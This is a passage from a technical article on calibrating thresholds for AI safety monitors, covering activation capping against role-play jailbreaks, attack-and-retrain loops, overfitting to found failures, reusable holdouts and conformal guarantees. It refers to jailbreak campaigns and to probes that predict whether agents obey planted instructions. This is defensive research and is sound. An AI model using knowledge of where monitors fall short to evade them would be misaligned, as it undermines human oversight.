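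Comparing detectors at a single operating point is also noisy. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, therefore averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives the low rates more influence than an ordinary AUC does. The average helps the developer choose a detector, but the developer still has to set one threshold before release.

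### Capping activations

Activation capping, which changes the activations instead of raising an alarm, also needs a threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open-weight models that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character push the activations towards the other end. If h is the activation, v the direction and ⟨h, v⟩ the projection of h onto v, the safeguard replaces h with

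h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and τ = 5, a projection of 7 gives a minimum of 0, so nothing changes. A projection of 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the safeguard adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. Lu and colleagues call this capping, but τ is a floor here, and low projections are suspicious.

To choose τ, the researchers collected 912,000 responses in which the models answered questions either as themselves or in one of many assigned roles. They compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections as thresholds, and also varied which layers to change. For each setting, they measured how often 1,100 role-play jailbreaks produced harmful answers and how well the model did on four tests of ordinary ability. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off, reducing harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on the ability tests.

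Lu and colleagues thus drew the candidates from typical responses and used the jailbreaks to help choose among them. They report the 60% reduction on the same prompts they used to compare settings, and they checked the chosen setting on a few separate conversations. Trying many settings on one set of prompts tends to make the best one look better than it is. With 1,100 prompts, this effect is probably small next to a 60% reduction, but all of these jailbreaks rely on role-play, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of attack.

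This safeguard also has no ordinary false positive rate. Lu and colleagues note that the average projection of normal assistant responses is close to the chosen τ. If those projections are roughly symmetric, the safeguard alters about half of normal responses. An alarm with that rate of false positives would be unacceptable, but altering half of normal responses may be harmless if the changes are small. Ability tests are used in place of the false positive rate, and they cover only instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

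### Feeding successful attacks back into the threshold

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, describe a system that revises its safeguards after successful attacks. A guard checks text for signs of dangerous biology, such as keywords, similarity in meaning to dangerous text, and long DNA or protein sequences. Each check has its own threshold, and any of them can block the text. With λ for the set of thresholds, JSR for the share of harmful prompts that the guard lets through and ε for the false positive limit, the objective is

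minimise JSR(λ) subject to FPR(λ) ≤ ε.

An automated attacker keeps changing its prompts based on earlier results. When a prompt gets through, developers add a rule, adjust the threshold or train the model on that prompt.

Without the limit ε, each round of successful attacks in such a loop would lower the thresholds and raise the false positive rate, as refitting on such attacks did in the invented example. Under the limit, a developer who lowers one threshold may have to raise another, so which checks get more of the budget would depend on the latest successful attacks.

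Meng and Zhang say they chose thresholds on a held-out validation set. They report the guard's performance on 60 prompts, half harmful and half safe, at three levels of strictness for the keyword list.

| Keyword list | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Medium | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Long | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The long list catches four more harmful prompts than the medium list and blocks eleven more safe ones. With only 30 safe prompts, one false alarm is a rate of 3.3%, so this test is too small to verify a limit such as 1%.

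After the full cycle of attacks and retraining, the guard's average recall rose from 67% to 91%, and its false positive rate fell from 27% to 3%. Threshold changes alone are unlikely to explain improvements this large in both rates. New rules, the retrained model or a different set of prompts probably contributed. The test was also not independent, since Meng and Zhang describe no campaign by another attacker and name replication on public test suites as a next step. They found no successful jailbreaks, but only against one attacker, whose earlier successful attacks had been used to help build the defence.

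### Anchoring on traffic or on found failures

A developer who fixes the false positive rate anchors the threshold on ordinary traffic, while one who fixes recall anchors it on found failures.

| | Anchored on ordinary traffic | Anchored on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the found failures | Does not affect the threshold | Affects it, most of all when failures are few |
| Selection bias from the search | Affects only the reported recall | Affects both the threshold and the reported recall |
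| Main danger | Recall in use may be very low | Harmless users may face many false alarms |
| How easily the danger shows | Hard to see, because missed failures leave no record | Easy to see in a sample of traffic |

Setting the threshold from traffic prevents the search from affecting the threshold, but the search still affects the safety claim. In the invented example, the developer still overstates recall at a threshold of 2.33. A separate campaign can then test that recall on failures that were not used to set the threshold, provided they were not used to build the score either. A probe trained on failures found by the search is biased by that search at any threshold.

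Traffic samples can also bias the threshold, because they may differ from the traffic that the safeguard later screens. Gao set a threshold for 10% false alarms on one set of harmless agent tasks and got 18.67% on another, a difference too large to be due to chance. Traffic also changes over time. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study that identifies ships by their radio signals, set a threshold for 5% false alarms and found a rate of 20.9% at least ten days later. Resetting the threshold on the first few hours of the new signals brought the rate back to 5.3%. Such updates need no new failures, so a developer can make them often.

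Real traffic may also contain a few attacks. If 0.05% of conversations are attacks that the safeguard catches, and the threshold is set to flag 0.1% of all conversations, only 0.05% of conversations are false alarms. This is fewer than intended, and recall is lower than it could be. For the same reason, the 0.050% refusal rate of the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is an upper limit on the share of traffic it refused by mistake.

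Basing the threshold on found failures makes most sense when a false alarm does little harm, as in the first stage of a cascade, or when a miss is so harmful that the developer will accept almost any number of false alarms. Even then, the threshold protects only against failures with scores similar to those of the failures the search found.

### Fitting with only a handful of failures

Some failure modes are so rare that a campaign finds fewer than ten examples. Meeting a recall target on so few failures is weak evidence of recall on new ones. To catch at least 90% of four failures, for example, the developer has to catch all four, so the threshold goes just below the lowest score. A fifth failure from the same mode is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, so it has a one-in-five chance of scoring lowest and being missed. The expected recall is therefore 80%. With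 n failures and the threshold set in the same way, it is n/(n + 1), so an expected recall of 90% requires nine failures.

The resulting threshold is also unstable. For the four mode C failures in the invented example, it would average about −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.7. One search could easily give a threshold of 0.67, with a false positive rate of 25%, and another a threshold of −0.73, with a rate of 77%. It is better to set the threshold on harmless cases, which are plentiful, and use the few failures to improve the score.

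Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. One group of probes got an equal number of negative examples, and the other got all that were available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. For the five best types of probe, using all the negatives raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. Extra harmless data therefore helps to build the score as well as to set the threshold.

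The benefit did not fully carry over to new material. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points, perhaps because the probes had learned more about what distinguishes spam from ordinary emails specifically.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. Many of the generated examples were nearly alike, so their effective sample size was smaller than their number.

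Another option is to ask the model a question about the task before reading its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that this made probes significantly more accurate, and they expected it to help most when there are few examples.

None of these methods measures how well the finished probe works. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure recall because spam and dishonest answers are easy to collect, and they had kept plenty for testing. They set aside no positive examples for tuning the probes, since a developer with only a handful could not spare any. Such a developer can hold the false positive rate at 1% but has almost no evidence about recall. Even catching all of four new failures would be weak evidence, because a probe with a recall of only 50% would do the same one time in 16.

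## How reusing the same failures overstates performance

Overfitting inflates recall by R(fit) − R(search). The size of this gap depends on how many choices the developer made using the same failures and how much each result revealed about those failures. Choosing one threshold on a fixed score inflates recall only slightly, but a few rounds of testing and repair can make the measured recall almost meaningless.

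### One threshold on a fixed score

Suppose a developer has 200 independent failures and a monitor whose scores owe nothing to them. Write R̂(τ) for measured recall at threshold τ and R(τ) for true recall over all the failures that the same search would return. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the difference at the worst threshold:

P(max over τ of |R̂(τ) − R(τ)| > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

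Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 400) = 0.096.

With 95% confidence, measured and true recall therefore differ by at most 9.6 percentage points at every threshold at once, so the limit holds even if the developer tries every threshold before choosing one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single threshold fixed in advance, gives the same 9.6 points.

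Trying every threshold adds little selection bias because a lower threshold catches every failure that a higher one does. Moving the threshold can therefore divide 200 failures into caught and missed in only 201 ways, out of 2²⁰⁰ possible ways.

The average overstatement is much smaller than the limit. To catch 90% of 200 failures, the developer puts the threshold just below the 21st-lowest score. Expected recall on new failures is then 180/201, or 89.6%, by the ranking argument used earlier for four failures. With 50 failures it is 45/51, or 88.2%.

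The limit is looser when failures are related. It is 19 points for 50 independent failures, but roughly 33 points for 50 related failures that carry only as much information as 17 independent ones.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers often use the same failures to choose much more than the threshold. A developer who compares five layers, four ways of pooling token scores and five training runs has 100 candidate probes, before trying any clustering settings. Each probe has its own score, so the inequality for one score no longer applies to the probe the developer selects.

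To see how much luck contributes, suppose K candidates all have the same true recall R at the same false positive rate. On n independent failures, each candidate's measured recall is roughly normal, with mean R and standard error √(R(1 − R)/n). The developer keeps the candidate with the highest measured recall, which on average is

R + m(K) × √(R(1 − R)/n).

Here m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. One draw falls below z with probability Φ(z), so all K do with probability Φ(z)ᴷ. The mean of this distribution gives m(10) = 1.54 and m(100) = 2.51. The table shows the winner's apparent recall when every candidate's true recall is 50%.

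| Failures | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent | 55% | 59% |
| 50 independent | 61% | 68% |
| 50 related, worth about 17 | 69% | 81% |

In every cell, the winner will catch half of the new failures.

The normal approximation works well when true recall is near 50%. With 50 failures and 100 candidates, an exact calculation also gives 68%. The approximation becomes inaccurate when true recall is near 100%. For a true recall of 90%, it gives 101%. In that case each candidate has a 0.5% chance of catching all 50 failures, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates catches them all is about 40%.

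The measured recalls of real candidates are correlated, because probes tested on the same failures tend to catch the same easy ones. If every pair of measured recalls has a correlation of r, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the error that all candidates share doesn't affect which one scores highest. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 candidates tested on 50 independent failures appears to have a recall of 56% instead of 68%.

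If one candidate is much better than the rest, it will win on almost any sample, and most of its lead will be real.

### Evidence that the effect can be small

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect using 36,000 trained models. They paired each of eight model designs with each of five benchmarks, drew 30 splits of the data for each pair, and trained 30 randomly chosen configurations on each split. They then picked the configuration with the highest accuracy on a validation set and the one with the highest accuracy on the test set, and compared the two on the test set.

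The second winner can never do worse in this comparison, but its average advantage was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on a test of recognising paraphrases. Rankings of the model designs hardly changed. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same configuration, so the advantage there was zero.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is less harmful than commonly believed and that researchers should report it openly. That is reasonable for benchmarks like theirs, which had between 2,767 and 60,000 examples. But a developer with 50 failures has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so chance can inflate measured performance much more. Fregonara and colleagues also used a random search, and they warn that a search steered by earlier results could overfit more.

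### Intrusion detectors

A September 2026 audit by Moon, Kim and Pyeon, *Where the Numbers Come From*, found a much larger effect. They inspected the code of nine detectors that look for attacks in records of how a computer's programs, files and network connections interact. Four used the labels of test attacks. Two used them to choose which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to report, one to decide which models to accept, and one, MAGIC, to set its alarm threshold. The MAGIC paper describes a threshold based on false positives among harmless data, but the released code sets it to reach a certain recall on the test attacks.

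Moon and colleagues measured the effect of choosing checkpoints this way by training 40 models in each of four configurations and evaluating seven checkpoints of each model. Their measure, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of attacks found, averaged over different levels of precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| Detector and dataset | Checkpoint chosen on test labels | Checkpoint chosen by the other 39 models' results | Last checkpoint |
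|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Choosing among only seven checkpoints nearly doubled the scores. Most of the gap comes from picking whichever checkpoint happened to suit each model on the test data. If earlier checkpoints were better because training went on too long, choosing each model's checkpoint by the average results of the other 39 models would have produced a similar gain. Those scores, in the middle column, are close to the last checkpoint's.

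The better detector on each dataset stayed the same, as in Fregonara and colleagues' rankings. But someone setting a safety threshold also needs to know how many attacks the safeguard will miss.

These four configurations are not typical of the audit. Across 30 configurations, using the last checkpoint lowered the average score in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032.

### A scanner tested on its own calibration models

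*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The tool measures how many standard deviations separate the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.0. Messenger says both thresholds came from the same 14 models used to evaluate them.

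The paper reports 100% correct classifications on those 14 models for any pass threshold from 3.5 to 4.5, and warns that this reflects the shared data. Messenger also left out each model in turn, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, and classified the one left out. With this method, 10 of the 14 models (71%) were classified correctly.

The drop from 100% to 71% overstates the overfitting, because the 100% does not match the paper's table of scores. In that table, two models with weakened safety score 4.54 and 5.45 and pass, while a model labelled as safety-trained scores 1.39 and counts as critical. The original thresholds therefore classify 11 of the 14 models correctly, and refitting them with each model left out in turn adds one error. The other three errors occur either way, so they come mainly from the score or the labels.

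The tool also reuses data to calculate the score itself, picking the layer with the greatest separation between 16 pairs of prompts and then reporting the separation of those same pairs. One model scored 8.37, above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95, which Messenger calculated by resampling the pairs. Messenger attributes this to the selection and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval. However, two other models scored below their intervals, so resampling is not a clean measure of the bias.

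### Repeated rounds of search and repair

In the cases so far, the candidates mostly existed before anyone saw the test results, but in a cycle of search and repair, developers use each test result to choose the next change. Suppose a safeguard catches 40 of 50 held-out failures. The developer reads the ten it missed, writes a rule for each, and runs the test again. Measured recall rises from 80% to 100%. If each rule also catches another 0.5% of all failures from the search, true recall rises only to 85%.

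*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of reuse from those of repetition. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by chance, and every additional round creates another opportunity for this to happen. Both effects would occur even with fresh test cases each time. Reuse adds a further problem, because later candidates depend on earlier results from the same cases used to evaluate them.

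One experiment measured the combined effect over 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies land by forest type, and one simple rule accepted whichever change most improved accuracy on a fixed test set. With 2,000 test cases, this rule accepted 13 changes per run. Across 30 runs, 75 of the accepted changes (19%) did not improve accuracy on 50,000 separate cases.

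Yet the final programs had improved by 7.0 percentage points on the separate cases, and the test set overstated this by only 0.4 points. With 10,000 test cases, the overstatement was 0.15 points. Reuse led the process to accept many useless changes but barely distorted the final measured improvement. However, few safety teams have 2,000 independent failures, and none of these changes was a rule written for a particular test case.

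### Adaptive data analysis

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what we can conclude from data when earlier answers determine later questions. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) asked how many cases are needed to answer m such questions accurately. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of m. If each question gets a fresh sample, the number grows in proportion to m. Reusing one sample and reporting exact averages is no better in the worst case. Adding random noise to each answer reduces the growth to roughly the square root of m, so 100 times as many questions require a little over 10 times as many cases.

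*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a synthetic experiment to show how badly reusing a holdout set can mislead. The experiment had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as its variables and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. The simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in both. A classifier that added up 500 of these variables, each with the sign of its correlation, was more than 63% accurate on both the training and the holdout set.

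Chance explains the 63%. About 32% of useless variables pass the check on the training set, and about 16% of those also pass on the holdout set with the same sign, which leaves roughly 500 of 10,000. Their correlations with the label in the holdout set average 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. The sum of these 500 variables has a signal of about 7.6 (500 × 0.015) and noise with a standard deviation of 22.4 (√500), so it has the right sign with probability Φ(7.6/22.4) = 63%.

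Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside simulations. The 2015 paper on statistical validity points to Kaggle data competitions, where final scores on unused data frequently revealed overfitting to the test set used for the public leaderboard. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a later meta-analysis that found little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions.

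One proposed reason that reusing a test set may cause limited overfitting is that having many possible labels makes the test set harder to exploit. This doesn't protect a safeguard that can only flag or pass. Another proposed reason is that competing models are similar, which applies to probes too.

### How the reusable holdout works

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the fitting set freely but learns about the holdout set only through the program's answers. The analyst can ask for any average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's recall at a given threshold. The program starts with a tolerance T, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B, the number of times it may reveal a disagreement between the two sets.

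1. It adds random noise to T, so that the analyst cannot work out the exact cutoff.
2. For each question, it calculates the average on the fitting set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy tolerance, with a little fresh noise added, it returns the average from the fitting set. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise, reduces B by one and draws new noise for the tolerance.
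5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

For example, if a candidate catches 92% of the fitting failures and 90% of the holdout failures, the program will probably report 92%. If the candidate catches only 80% of the holdout failures, the program might report 81%, and the budget shrinks.

The noise limits how much any single holdout case can influence an answer, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot learn enough about particular cases to fit the next candidate to them. Dwork and colleagues found essentially no overfitting to the holdout set in the coin-flip experiment, using a tolerance of 4 points and noise of about 1 point.

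Those settings were looser than the proof requires. The theorem needs about a million holdout cases to guarantee answers to ten questions within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use. A developer with 200 failures could still run the program and might well benefit, but could not claim the guarantee.

### Revealing only pass or fail

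A simpler way to protect the holdout set is to reveal less in each answer. If each answer can take one of A values, then after nine answers the tenth candidate is one of at most A⁹ possibilities, and this set of possibilities doesn't depend on the holdout set. The error bound must cover all of them.

With 200 failures, the limit on the error is 9.6 percentage points for a candidate fixed in advance. For the tenth candidate, it is 16 points if the developer was told only "pass" or "fail" for each earlier candidate, and 36 points if the developer was told how many failures each one caught. If the developer has seen which failures each earlier candidate missed, the bound places no limit on the error. These are worst cases, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

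Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, recommend revealing only pass or fail and stopping after one or a few passes. If the developer stops at the first pass, a tenth test can follow only one sequence of answers, nine failures in a row, so the ten candidates count as if the developer had fixed them in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok also note that under Thresholdout, every candidate that badly overfits the fitting set uses up some of the budget, so a developer who tries many poor ideas soon exhausts it.

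Sun and colleagues extend the pass-or-fail approach to processes that continue after a success. The only feedback their method gives the program that proposes changes is which change, if any, the method accepted. The method also requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. On the smaller test set, it accepted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13. None of the changes accepted across the 60 runs was useless, and the final improvement was about as large as the best competing method's.

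### What the reusable holdout cannot fix

All these methods protect only against overfitting. Their proofs assume that the holdout cases are independent draws from the population the developer cares about, but a holdout set of found failures comes from the search. In the invented example, the threshold of 1.36 catches 90% of found failures and 77% of failures in use. A perfect reusable holdout would still give an estimate of about 90%.

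They also don't account for changes in the search. After each repair, a new campaign looks for whatever the new safeguard misses. The old holdout set contains failures that an earlier search found against an earlier safeguard. A developer could preserve that set perfectly over ten rounds and still learn nothing from it about the attacks the tenth campaign would find. If the developer also retrains the underlying model, some of the old prompts may no longer produce failures, and those that still do may not be typical even of the old search.

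### Paying for a fresh campaign each round

The alternative is to test every new version on new failures, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does. It freezes each candidate before collecting a new audit sample and divides the permitted error among the candidates. Its guarantee does not cover unrestricted reuse of a sample.

The table compares what each approach requires to keep measured recall within 10 points of true recall in all ten rounds, with 95% confidence. All the figures are worst-case calculations that assume the failures are independent.

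| Arrangement | Independent failures needed |
|---|---|
| One set, ten candidates fixed in advance | 300 |
| One set, pass or fail only, stopping at the first pass | 300 |
| One set, pass or fail only, continuing after passes | about 530 |
| A fresh set of 300 in each round | 3,000 |
| One set, number caught reported each round | about 3,900 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | about 1,000,000 |

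Over ten rounds, fresh campaigns need about six times as many failures as a single reused set that reveals only pass or fail. They need fewer than a reused set that reports exact counts, at least if the developer wants a guarantee. By its published formula, Thresholdout requires fewer cases than fresh samples only once the number of questions exceeds roughly 3,000 times the budget.

A fresh campaign takes more resources, but it also tests the current system with the current search, which no reused set can do. Afterwards, the developer can read every failure the safeguard missed and make detailed repairs, because the next round will use different cases.

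Most developers lack the resources to collect 300 independent failures in every round. They can use old failures freely while designing repairs, reserve a second set for tests that report only pass or fail, and run a fresh search campaign before release. The recall they report should come from that last campaign, measured once after the safeguard is frozen.

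## Statistical guarantees for a threshold and what they assume

After freezing the monitor, a developer can use fresh cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, for example that, with 95% confidence, it flags at most 5% of harmless conversations. The usual guarantees hold for any distribution of scores, but they assume that the cases used to set the threshold resemble those the monitor will see in use. Cases produced by a search steered by the monitor don't meet this assumption.

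### Certifying a false positive rate

Suppose a developer scores m harmless cases, sets the threshold at the highest score and flags only cases above it. Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold's false positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below s, which requires all m cases to have scored below s. Each independent case has a 95% chance of scoring below s, so the chance that the false positive rate is above 5% is 0.95ᵐ. With 59 cases, this is 4.8%.

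In general, to certify a rate α with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the developer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Harmless cases needed for a guarantee on average | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The middle column comes from the ranking rule for setting a threshold.

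A larger sample lets the developer use a lower threshold. If the threshold is set at the r-th highest score in a sample of m cases, the rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of those cases belong to the highest-scoring share α of all harmless cases. With 100 cases and α = 5%, the chance that at most one case belongs to that share is 3.7%, and the chance that at most two do is 11.8%. The developer can therefore use the second-highest score as the threshold, but not the third-highest.

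*SwarmReconGuard* set its threshold at the third-highest of 299 scores, for an average rate of 1%. With 95% confidence, the rate at that threshold is at most about 2.1%, and guaranteeing 1% at the same confidence would require using the highest score. In the invented example, the highest of 299 harmless scores averages 2.88, and recall in use is 34% at that threshold, compared with 50% at 2.33. With 10,000 harmless cases, the developer could use the 84th-highest score, about 2.39, and recall in use would be 49%. Since harmless traffic is usually plentiful, most developers can avoid most of this loss.

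The calculation applies to one threshold on one score, chosen without looking at the calibration cases. If a developer certifies ten versions of a safeguard, each on its own data and with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 40%. Keeping the total at 5% means allowing each version a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the minimum number of calibration cases per version from 59 to 104.

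### Certifying a miss rate

The argument also works for failures, starting from the low end of the scores. Suppose the developer puts the threshold just below the lowest of n independent found failures. Its miss rate exceeds β only if none of the n belongs to the lowest-scoring share β of failures, which has a probability of (1 − β)ⁿ. For 50 failures, setting this to 5% gives

β = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

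The threshold misses none of the 50, but with 95% confidence the developer can rule out only miss rates above 5.8%.

If the 50 failures form ten groups of close relatives, the cautious approach is to count ten independent units. The limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, and applies to groups instead of individual failures. With 95% confidence, at most 26% of new groups of similar size from the same search would contain a failure that scores below the threshold. The groups should come from the records, for instance one group for each seed prompt, because groups that an algorithm forms from the failures themselves aren't independent draws.

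Either limit applies only to failures that the same search would return. In the invented example, a threshold of 1.01 misses 5.8% of the failures that the search finds and 16% of those that occur in use. The certificate would be correct, but in use the safeguard would miss almost three times the share of failures that the developer expected.

### Rows and units

Certificates for false positives depend just as much on whether the developer counts rows or tasks. If rows are independent, a 5% false positive rate per row gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive in a task with five rows, 40% with ten and 64% with 20.

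Rows in one task are rarely independent, so the row rate doesn't determine the task rate. With a 5% row rate and ten rows per task, the task rate can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks always cause all the false alarms, to 50%, if no two rows of a task ever trigger together. Gao points out that testing more rows can't show where in this range the task rate falls.

The remedy is to take the highest row score from each task and apply the order-statistic bound to those maxima. Ten thousand rows from 40 tasks then count as 40 units, which is too few to certify a bound of 5%.

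### An audit of four alarm policies

Gao applied these rules to activation probes in four settings, using a procedure that froze each choice before the next step.

1. Declare what the monitor predicts, what information it can use, when it reads that information and what counts as one alarm.
2. Split the data so that versions of the same request or task stay together, and fit the monitors on one part.
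3. Freeze the monitors. On separate calibration data, take the highest score of each harmless unit and choose the lowest threshold that the order-statistic bound allows.
4. Flag only scores strictly above the threshold, and check for ties. If no threshold qualifies, abstain.
5. Run the test once, keep failed runs in the record and report rates per unit.

In the first setting, Models Under Pressure, the monitor classifies whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation. In the second, LASR, it predicts, before a model has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction, using the agent's activations from just after the agent encountered it. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

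The table gives the results of the main activation probe. A negative unit is one without the event the probe predicts. The last two columns show the false positive rate and recall.

| Setting | Negative units for calibration | AUC | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
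| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | abstained | abstained |

Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both thresholds, and no monitor reached it. The target is arbitrary, but the four settings fall short of it for different reasons.

ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data to certify a false positive rate of at most 10%. That requires 29 negative units, and there were only 23, so the threshold was infinite and the monitor could never raise an alarm. Its false positive rate was therefore 0%, but reporting only that figure would have been misleading because the monitor would also miss every failure.

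LASR had enough data, but too many real events scored in the same range as the highest-scoring negatives. Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false positive rates. This reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it raised recall from 78% to 81% and lowered false positives from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at 5% made recall much worse, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the experiment shows only that AUC and recall at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

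In AgentDojo, the threshold set on the calibration tasks flagged more harmless units than expected on the test tasks. With 95% confidence, the 10% threshold should have flagged at most 8.9% of harmless units. It flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%, and a monitor that combined activations with text flagged 15, or 20%. If the test units had come from the same distribution as the calibration units, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 570.

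On AgentDojo, a secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. The AUC compares single attempts, whereas an alarm had to exceed the second-highest of 100 maxima, each taken over up to ten safe attempts at one case. With no detections in 38 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on recall is 7.6%, so even this small sample is enough to show that the monitor would catch few unsafe cases of this kind.

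The choice of ten attempts per case greatly affects the measured detection rate. At the 5% threshold, a monitor that read only text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, and 2 of 38 with ten. Gao describes the ten-attempt unit as a stress test for systems that may retry a task, not an estimate for a system that runs each task once.

In Models Under Pressure, adding activations to a text-based monitor still raised recall at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%. In LASR, recall rose from 61% to 72%, and the advantage persisted after Gao removed test requests that also appeared in the training data.

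The audit has a single author and small samples, and the two tests planned in advance both used one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters. In the other two settings, Gao had seen earlier results before fixing the analysis. The audit does not test attackers who adapt to the monitor or measure the consequences of false alarms. It therefore can't show how often activation monitors fail in general, but it gives clear examples of monitors with a good AUC and an unusable threshold.

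### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the ranking rule to other kinds of loss. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, which can only go up or only go down as the threshold moves. *CORA* applies it to agents that operate phone apps. *CORA* (2026) lets an action go ahead if its risk score is at most τ, and counts a loss of 1 when the action is harmful and goes ahead. With n labelled actions for calibration, it chooses the highest τ for which

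(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 calibration actions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. The 1 added to the nine counts the next action as if it were harmful and got through. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of new actions will be harmful and go ahead.

That limit is a share of all actions, not of harmful ones. If 10% of actions are harmful, a safeguard can let half of them through and still meet it. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, a safeguard that never acts meets even a 1% limit. A developer who wants a guarantee about recall has to calibrate on failures alone and count misses among them. With a threshold just below the lowest-scoring of n failures, the average miss rate is at most 1/(n + 1), which matches the ranking argument for a handful of failures.

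*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares guarantees that hold on average with guarantees that hold with high probability, and notes that high-probability guarantees give stronger assurance but require a stricter threshold and typically a larger calibration set. For example, certifying 5% takes 19 cases for a guarantee on average and 59 for one with high probability.

The developer also has to choose the unit. *ConfGuard* (2026), a safeguard for language-model agents that predict when machines need maintenance, treats the whole history of one engine as a unit, so measurements within a history can depend on each other in any way. A limit of 1% requires 99 histories, but the paper's experiment had only 50 in each calibration half. The threshold therefore became infinite and the monitor never intervened, like Gao's monitor in ST-WebAgentBench.

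### How a steered search breaks exchangeability

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new failure must be as likely to score lowest as any of the old ones. The 95% confidence certificates need the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

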